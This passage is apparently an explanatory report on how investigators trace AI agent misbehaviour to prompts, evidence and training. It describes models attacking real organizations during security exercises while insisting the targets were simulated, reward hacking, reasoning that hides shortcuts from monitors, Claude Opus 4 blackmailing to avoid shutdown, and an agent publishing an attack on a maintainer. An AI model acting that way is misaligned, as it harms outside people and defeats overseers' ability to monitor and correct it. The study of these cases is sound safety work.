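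All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. The incidents comprised seven runs, four by Claude Opus 4.7 and one each by Claude Mythos 5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and an internal research model.

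In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, meaning a flaw in the models' own conduct. Anthropic concluded that the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise because they had been told they had no internet access, and it thought this mistake was arguably reasonable. It based its conclusion about the instruction's effect mainly on the models' written reasoning.

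### How two models responded to edited evidence

For the September assessment, Anthropic cut each transcript at a chosen action, changed something the model had just read, and let the model continue many times. Another language model then judged whether each continuation contained the harmful action. For longer continuations, a Claude model made up the tools' responses.

Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems had installed it. The researchers edited the transcript just before the model committed to this plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. But it went ahead with the plan in about 45% of continuations whether the evidence pointed to a real system, a fake one, or was unchanged. Editing the transcript earlier, before the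 model had done anything harmful, gave the same pattern.

Mythos 5 changed its behavior when one line in the output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. It never went ahead by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that it had reached a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's site and the name nearly matched the fictional target's. The researchers measured how often it kept interacting with the real system after each of three edits.

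| What the researchers added | Runs that continued to interact with the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real and years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the runs in the 23% only read pages or data. More aggressive actions, such as changing data or trying to get around a login, fell from 20.8% to 2.1%.

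The edits suggest that the two incidents had different causes, although in both a model attacked a real organization while trying to complete an exercise. Opus 4.7 acted on a mistaken assumption about permission, and a clear statement about permission stopped it. Evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than it changed its actions.

Mythos 5 responded to a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope, but the effect wore off quickly. It stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder came last in the prompt, in 55% when one of its own turns came after the reminder, and in 40% when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs the instruction. The reminder's wording was the same each time, so an investigator who tests an instruction at one position in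 the prompt can't assume the result holds at another.

In these experiments, the edits that Anthropic describes changed later evidence, the model's reasoning or other instructions, but left the false sentence about internet access in the prompt. How much that sentence contributed is therefore still unknown. A direct test would replace it with a true one and rerun each exercise from the beginning. In July, Anthropic thought that a true sentence might have changed the models' behavior, and that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept them off the internet altogether. The scope reminders give some support to the second idea, although they came partway through a run.

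Anthropic acknowledges another drawback of starting in the middle. The model sees hundreds of its own earlier actions, some of them already harmful, and may continue in the same way partly because of them. An edit at action 67 can show what affected the next step, but not why the model started acting that way.

### A good outcome that may have been luck

The internal research model, the newest of the three, broke into an outside company's system, then recognized that the company was real and stopped without prompting. In the July account, Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that more advanced models respond more appropriately.

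When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, the model stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. Replacing the company's name with a fictional one reduced the rate to zero. These reruns showed, as the original transcript could not, that the evidence of a real company helped cause the stop, even though the model usually carried on despite it.

A 5.5% rate of stopping within ten actions is hard to extrapolate to a longer run. If each stretch of ten actions were independent, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions depend strongly on each other, a model that has carried on once might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

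The researchers also wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning and let the model continue it. The model stopped every time when this text stated that the situation was real, and never when it stated that the internet was simulated. With a neutral opening, the model stopped 14% of the time, compared with 5.5% when the researchers added nothing. Inserting text may therefore have had an effect of its own, so it is fairer to compare the other two openings with the neutral one.

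Offering the model a way out also had a large effect. The researchers changed the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. When they reran the task from the point where the model's original target had shut down, the model gave up within four turns every time. The lack of an acceptable way to quit was apparently one of the causes. A search for a single offending instruction would have overlooked it, because the problem was a missing instruction.

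### Changing the model and keeping the prompt

An investigator can't delete training from a model like a sentence from a prompt, but can give the same transcript to a different model, as Anthropic did with several. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of reruns, the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. On the research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never declined. Training clearly made a difference, but no model was the safest in every situation. These reruns can't show what in the models' training made them differ.

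A model that continues another model's transcript starts from actions that it might never have taken itself. Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises that the models started from scratch, in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. In 150 runs, the rates of severely harmful actions, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, were 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The rate for the older Opus 4.7 was 22%, so the rates don't fall steadily from one generation to the next.

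The absolute numbers are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the automated system running the exercises tried to provoke bad behavior. More seriously, in every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning correctly described at least part of the situation as fake, so Anthropic can't tell from these runs how often the same model would act this way if it mistook real systems for fake ones.

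A similar question came up after the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, so the misconfiguration that Anthropic had first emphasized played no part. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. Reruns in a simulation can't easily separate these explanations, since a model that detects tests will also detect the reruns.

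### Why Anthropic withdrew its July account

In September, Anthropic acknowledged that it had been too confident in July about the models' beliefs, since its only evidence for them was the models' own statements. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish the task. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, but that misconfiguration no longer excuses what the models did.

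In one of several experiments that led to the change, researchers showed each tool result from the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified only 1% of them that way.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers asked the fresh copies a direct question, while the model had not addressed that question at all in its original reasoning for 27% of the results. But it had described another 72% as part of a simulation, so it was evidently able to recognize evidence that it explained away during the run.

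The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. That figure later fell almost to zero and was still near zero when the model published the package. After the harness compacted the conversation for the second time, it jumped to about 40%. Because the model's answers changed when the harness shortened the conversation, they are a poor guide to what it had concluded from the evidence.

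The model also acknowledged possible harm twice as often, 27% of the time rather than 13%, when the researchers described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, 56% of the time it switched to saying that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

Finally, Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's activations into short English descriptions. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence. Together, these experiments show that the model's answers depended on things other than the evidence, which undermines an account built on those answers, but they don't show that the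 model was lying.

All of this comes from Anthropic's investigation of its own products. The company has agreed to give METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published findings on these four incidents yet.

Investigators need to verify a transcript before rerunning an agent from it, because resampling from a false transcript would give precise rates for something that never happened. In its work on a separate incident at OpenAI, METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

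### How far to trust a model's written reasoning

Written reasoning is still useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded instead of doing the task. A second model could detect reward hacking in coding agents far better when it read their reasoning than when it saw only their actions and outputs, even if it was weaker than the agent it monitored.

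In the Mythos 5 incident, by contrast, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions. The reasoning's repeated statements that everything was simulated had apparently misled the monitor too. Access to the reasoning therefore helps a monitor when the model openly describes its misconduct, but can mislead it when the model has convinced itself that it is doing nothing wrong.

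Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a result from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its newest model. Google examined a small training run, not used for any product, that had penalized signs of shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

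Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. A single small run can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model, but it does show that the absence of shortcuts from the reasoning is only weak evidence that the model didn't take any.

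A deployer usually can't find out whether its model has had such training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that accidents of this kind at Anthropic could produce misleading reasoning that leads people to judge bad behavior unintentional. It adds that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning for the claims in its risk report.

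Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of resampling, whose results depend on details of the setup. But among automatically graded results, it has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient will affect both conditions about equally. Such a comparison is better evidence of which instruction caused an action than the model's own explanation, which is reliable only if the model knows why it acted and reports the reason accurately.

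An investigator can treat the agent's reasoning as a source of hypotheses and test them by rerunning the agent. If the travel agent wrote that it sent the itineraries directly because the firm did not want staff involved, the firm should delete the instruction about staff and rerun the agent. If the rate of direct sending fell from 60% to 5%, that would support the explanation. If it stayed at 60%, the explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete. The firm should also test causes that the agent never mentioned, such as the organizer's wording. The firm would probably have only a summary of the reasoning, so an explanation missing from the summary might still be in the full text that the developer holds.

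## How can a behavior be traced to a model's training?

In the invented travel firm example, the agent still disclosed the ninth itinerary in 2% of the reruns that had neither the firm's sentence about staff nor the organizer's original wording. Its readiness to send documents without asking probably came from its training, which is the hardest layer to trace.

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers refer to everything after pretraining as post-training.

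Each example or reward changes a huge number of weights by tiny amounts. The finished weights are the total of all these changes and don't show what each one contributed. Even a developer that has kept every training file has no index that links an action to the training that produced it.

The direct test would be to retrain the model without the suspected material. This takes a lot of computing even for small models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours for each version of a model with 6.9 billion weights. Investigators also have to know what to remove, which is difficult because a reward in one setting can change behavior in others.

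### How OpenAI traced the goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, a mostly harmless habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how the company traced the habit to a reward.

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The timing suggested that the increase came from the new model, but didn't show which part of its training had caused it.

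The next clue came with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and the one named "Nerdy" accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality. OpenAI inferred that the model wasn't just picking up an internet fashion, which would have spread more evenly. But the concentration could have come from either the prompt or the training. Nerdy's system prompt asked the model to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness, and OpenAI thinks this explains part of the pattern.

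Mentions of goblins and gremlins were rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that the training that taught models to adopt a personality was the cause. It used Codex to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning for the same task, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses that contained either word.

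This comparison keeps the task constant but not the rest of the response. A response that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored the playfulness. The model would learn to mention goblins either way, but the difference matters for the remedy. If the reward favored playfulness, penalizing the word "goblin" would leave the model's tendency to use similar words in place. OpenAI later found that the model had also developed tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate.

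The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not explain why goblins also appeared without that prompt. OpenAI measured mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. The two increases could also have had a common cause, but OpenAI identified a plausible route for the transfer. Developers often reuse a model's own responses for supervised fine-tuning, so rewarded responses that mentioned goblins could teach the habit again without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found many such responses in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

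OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward but with everything else unchanged. Mentions of goblins fell after it retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, but this shows the effect of the prompt, not of the reward. The explanation is still convincing, because several kinds of evidence agree and the proposed mechanism is simple. The behavior was also easier to trace because mentions of goblins can be counted with a keyword search, which would not work for a tendency to send documents without asking.

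OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it suppressed the habit in Codex with an instruction. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction, which bans mention of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the ban was in a file OpenAI had published with the Codex software. OpenAI has since provided a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

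An investigator reading logs from a session in which the ban worked would find no goblins, even though the habit was still in the weights. If the investigator then removed the ban and the goblins returned, the test would show that the ban had been suppressing them, but not which reward had produced them.

### An inconclusive search at Anthropic

Anthropic had less success tracing the biased reasoning behind Claude Mythos 5's conduct in the cybersecurity incidents. It searched the model's training for a source and found no single root cause.

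Anthropic first used language models to look for biased reasoning in RL episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes across five models. In the most common form in Mythos 5's training, the model recognized it was breaking a rule but went ahead because the tests would not check for it. The overall rate for Mythos 5 fell from 3.4% early in RL to 2.0% late in RL. Anthropic inferred that its training did not directly encourage the behavior, since rewarded behavior should become more common.

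A rarer pattern resembled the incidents more closely. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying the environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in tasks on mock websites and applications, some of which had flaws that blocked the intended solution. The model guessed passwords, reset other accounts and, in one case, paid for a ticket with a coworker's credit card. This pattern also became less common over training.

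A falling rate doesn't rule out the rewards as a cause, because it is an average over many kinds of task. A few flawed tasks could have rewarded an excuse while the rest discouraged it. Training could also have taught the model to expect simulations without rewarding any bad reasoning. Many of its training environments were simulations, and the model was right about the mock websites. Anthropic suspects that its models may therefore assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, the cause may be an assumption that was usually correct in training but dangerous outside it, rather than a faulty reward.

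Anthropic also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved midway through RL. One run produced the released Mythos 5. The other included more alignment environments, such as tasks with a legitimate obstacle where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 (most biased), was about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the other. This is good evidence that the added environments reduce biased reasoning, but not of what caused it.

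The choice of which Mythos 5 to release may have contributed. Anthropic had trained one version with a few early alignment environments, and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks removing the environments was a mistake that probably made the model more misaligned. Because the versions differed in both the environments and the penalty, comparing them cannot show how much either change mattered.

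That penalty would interest someone investigating the travel agent, because a model that has learned not to ask unnecessary questions might also ask fewer necessary ones, such as whether all nine people were still in the group. Nobody outside the developer could guess that the model had changed in this way, but an audit trail of its life cycle could record the change.

Researchers can also add a suspected cause to a model's training and see whether the behavior appears. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking. In a simulation, this variant attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, in 38% of runs. Eight production models, including Mythos 5, never did. Reward hacking in training can therefore lead to attacks of this kind, but the experiment does not establish that it caused the real incidents.

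### Did stories about hostile AI teach Claude to blackmail?

In 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down. Anthropic later wrote on X that this behavior originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Palat, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

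The research behind the statement is more cautious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have encouraged it by accident. Other training, such as that for technical skills, might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, leaving the model to fall back on what it learned in pretraining. They favor the last explanation because almost all of the safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. They think the model most likely learned from science fiction how an AI behaves in such a situation.

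Some of the evidence comes from a related test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Apparently the safety training had improved the character "Claude" more than the model's general idea of an AI.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that a scaled-down version of post-training slightly reduced misaligned behavior in a smaller model, then stopped helping. This is evidence against the idea that safety training was encouraging blackmail. But the scaled-down version focused on alignment data, so it provides little evidence about the side effects of training for technical skills.

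The researchers also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on invented stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs with a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later RL.

These results are fairly good evidence of a gap in safety training, but much weaker evidence that text about hostile AI caused the blackmail, because nobody removed that text and retrained the model. The model may instead have drawn on stories about people, since pretraining text also includes people who blackmail others to protect themselves, and a scenario with a secret affair and an imminent shutdown resembles a thriller. A successful remedy doesn't identify the cause either. Kutasov and colleagues got equally good results with conversations in which Claude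 advises users on their own ethical dilemmas, but a lack of such conversations is an implausible cause of the blackmail.

Tice and colleagues tested this more directly. They pretrained four versions of a model on different text, then had each choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. They had written synthetic documents about AIs in similar situations for some of the scenarios but not others.

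| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected these models. But the filter removed general discussion of AI along with the hostile portrayals, so we can't tell from the second row which of them mattered. Adding documents about misaligned AIs is a more specific test. It raised the rate by only six points and had no effect on the other scenarios. After post-training, the model trained on those documents made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one.

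The experiments used small models, and choosing between two written options is very different from sending a blackmail email. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's alignment, and notes that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its developer trained it to be. Hostile portrayals of AI may well have contributed to the blackmail, but the experiments did not establish that they were its original source.

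### Estimating the influence of one example

OpenAI and Anthropic both started with a suspected cause. Influence functions are meant to find possible causes by ranking training examples by how much they affected an output. They estimate, without retraining the model, how the output would differ if the model had been trained without a given example.

The method starts with the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per weight, giving how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. If an example and an output have similar gradients, learning from the example also made the output more likely. The method then corrects for curvature, which reflects how firmly the training data as a whole hold each weight in place. A single example has little effect on a firmly held weight. In symbols,

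influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where z is the training example, z′ is the output, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H is the curvature.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The output's gradient is (2, 1), example A's is (4, 0) and example B's is (0, 4). Without the correction for curvature, A's influence is 2 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 8 and B's is 2 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4, so A looks twice as important. If the curvature is 8 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the correction reduces A's influence to 8/8 = 1 and leaves B's at 4/1 = 4, so B ranks above A.

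For a real model, H would have a row and a column for each of its billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, published by Anthropic in 2023, extended the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. Anthropic hoped the results would show how models generalize. If the most influential examples nearly repeat the output, the model may be splicing together memorized text, whereas examples related only by theme would suggest that it has learned a broader concept.

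The formula assumes that training has reached a point of lowest loss, but developers usually stop before then. Retraining also involves chance, so the true effect of removing an example can vary between runs. Redundancy can also hide an example's influence, as it does in prompts. If a thousand examples teach a model to act without asking, removing any one of them will change almost nothing.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method finds the right examples. They removed all the training sentences they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and retrained the model. For the cases that the original model got right and the retrained one got wrong, they checked how many of the ten most influential examples had the property.

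On average, influence scores favored the relevant data. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten training examples had the relevant property. For sentences such as "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. Many of the other examples were related to the output, but less directly. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top examples for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, for instance Paris but not France.

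Facts were also hard to remove. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts with enough support in its training text. After the researchers deleted the sentences that linked each pair of names and retrained the model, it still got about 60% of those facts right. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test, or may have come from sentences the filter missed. But if deleting the obvious sources of a simple fact often fails to remove it, the sources of a disposition will be even harder to isolate. These were small models of an old design. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to "unwarranted blame".

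### From single outputs to traits

Someone investigating an agent usually wants to explain a general tendency rather than one sentence. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the single output in the formula with a pattern in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil". The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow flaw, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

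Researchers fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion weights on datasets in which half the examples were harmful. They then scored the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the models. The trait became substantially weaker in every setting. A simpler version, which only measures how strongly an example activates the pattern, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. It often worked about as well.

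*Concept Influence* provides the best evidence that such methods can guide a correction, because the researchers checked their rankings by retraining. But they used small fine-tuning datasets that they knew contained a problem, so the paper does not show that the method could find the source of an unknown problem in a large commercial model's full training data.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found that removing or keeping high-scoring examples changes how misaligned a model becomes. But the most influential examples differed between models, and the researchers could not explain what made them influential. An investigator who used one model as a stand-in for another could therefore blame the wrong data.

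Sometimes a behavior may not come from any single bad example. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes an experiment with synthetic records of agents at work, generated by a model that had been told to act harmfully. The researchers removed the harmful actions, and someone reading the remaining records one at a time would have seen nothing wrong, but a model trained on them was still misaligned. The researchers suspect that the tendency was spread thinly through the data, perhaps in which tools the agent chose or the order in which it called them.

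### Matching outputs to training text

Searching the training data for the model's own words is much faster. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all the training data. For one of these models, the system searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds per response.

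The system is fast because it searches a sorted index. The index lists every position in the training text, alphabetically by the words that follow, so the system can look up a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the data, keeps those with the rarest combinations of words, and displays the documents that contain them. In one example, it matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in a story by the model to fan fiction about hobbits.

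Liu and colleagues caution that a match does not mean the document caused the output. The model may have learned a phrase from many places or put it together itself. A small change in wording can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did much worse than a competing method on passages longer than 15 tokens when the code's variables had been renamed.

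An action is even harder to match than a sentence. The travel agent's call to the email tool consisted mostly of an address and nine attachments, which would match nothing useful. Text search also can't find a reward, because a reward is a number assigned during training. A search for "goblin" would have found fairy tales and the contaminated fine-tuning examples, but not the Nerdy reward that had started the problem.

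### What outsiders can do

Deployers and users of closed models may have a general description of the training data, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, but they can't use it to trace a particular action to a particular training example.

A deployer that fine-tunes a model itself is in a better position, because it has the fine-tuning data and can inspect it both before and after training. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen and Bruce W., 2026), an AI read fine-tuning datasets and predicted which kinds of misalignment they would cause. Its forecasts were well above chance but not yet reliable enough to use for deciding what to train on.

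Researchers without access to a closed model can test a proposed cause of its behavior on an open model, as Tice and colleagues did for text about AI. The result can show that a certain kind of data can produce the behavior, but not that the closed model learned it that way.

Outsiders can also measure how behavior changes from one model version to the next, which is how ChatGPT's users helped expose the goblins. The travel firm could give the same test bookings and the same prompt to several dated versions of its model and count how often each one asks before sending documents. If the rate dropped sharply between two versions, the firm would know something had changed on the developer's side, either in training or in the hidden system message. The firm could then ask whether the developer had begun to penalize clarifying questions between those dates. The developer could check by comparing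 the rewards for responses that asked with the rewards for responses that went ahead, much as OpenAI did with the goblins.

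## What did investigations of misbehaving chatbots and agents find?

In most incidents that have drawn public attention, the company whose product misbehaved also held the records of the prompt, the model version and the training.

### An unauthorized change to Grok's prompt

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of X, the social network xAI owns, can tag Grok in a post to get a public reply. In mid-May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects.

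xAI blamed the bot's configuration. It announced that someone had changed the system prompt on May 14 without authorization, telling Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person or publish the record of the change.

Grok's public replies gave this account some support. Grok raised the same subject with people who had asked about many different things, which suggests a standing instruction rather than anything in their requests. But the replies couldn't show whether anyone at xAI had approved the instruction, and responsibility depends heavily on that. An approved instruction would have been company policy, but if someone added it without approval, that would suggest xAI had weak control over who could edit the prompt. Someone outside the company could have checked this if xAI had shown them an audit trail of prompt versions and approvals.

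xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code along with its history of edits. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Less than two months later, unwanted instructions got into the prompt again.

### Sixteen hours of old instructions

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports two explanations from the company's side. In one, Musk wrote on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which blamed both the users and the model's readiness to obey them. But Grok made some of its Nazi references without being asked, so manipulation by users could not be the whole explanation.

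Late on July 11, xAI instead blamed a code change upstream of the bot, which had added instructions that the company had retired. The instructions were active for 16 hours, from about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 to about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI said that the change was independent of the language model behind Grok.

xAI used ablation to identify three passages as the main culprits. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok favor engaging answers over its values and go along with whatever hateful posts were already in a thread.

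The explanation is plausible and more specific than the one xAI gave in May. But xAI gave no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line, whereas OpenAI's account of its goblin problem included many figures. The exact wording of the lines is also slightly uncertain, because when xAI explained the effect of the line about tone, it quoted an instruction to "follow the tone and context", a phrase that does not appear in its list of the three passages.

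The claim that the model was not involved is harder to accept. It may well be true if it means only that xAI had not changed the weights that night. But none of the three passages was an instruction to praise Hitler, and xAI wrote that they led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances". A model trained to keep to those values more firmly might only have been rude when given the same passages. Ablation can show that the passages were necessary for this model to misbehave, but xAI would have had to test them on other models to show that this one made no difference.

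X users could see Grok's replies and when it posted them, and xAI published the new system prompt on GitHub. But outsiders could not use the new prompt to confirm what the prompt had contained on July 8, who had originally written the retired lines, or why the company had stopped using them.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

Outsiders could see much more of a problem that surfaced the same month. When people asked the newly released Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. Willison (2025) described these searches before xAI explained them, and anyone with access to Grok 4 could ask a similar question and see what it searched for.

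xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, places the cause in the model's reasoning. Asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But since it knew that xAI had made it, it looked up what the company or Musk had said in order to match their views. On this account no instruction had told it to search for Musk. The habit came from what training had taught the model about itself, combined with a search tool that let it act on that knowledge.

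xAI nevertheless fixed the problem in the prompt. It added a line saying that responses must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Like OpenAI's ban on goblins, such a line may only suppress the habit.

A second problem arose partly from an earlier incident. Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme, which came from output during the July 8 failure. xAI added another line telling the model not to trust third-party sources about its own identity, and later extended that line.

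Both edits are public on GitHub, so outsiders can compare the old and new wording. They still have to trust that the published file is the one xAI's servers use. If xAI sent a fingerprint of the system prompt with each response, people could check that too.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name.

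MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software for running an agent on one's own computer. OpenClaw stores the agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. This file becomes part of the prompt, and the agent can edit it. The operator, whose identity was at first unknown, was both deployer and user.

Shambaugh investigated first, before anyone had admitted to running the agent. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on his blog, The Shamblog, describes how a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him a way to extract the agent's activity from GitHub. According to the data, the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The hit piece appeared eight hours in.

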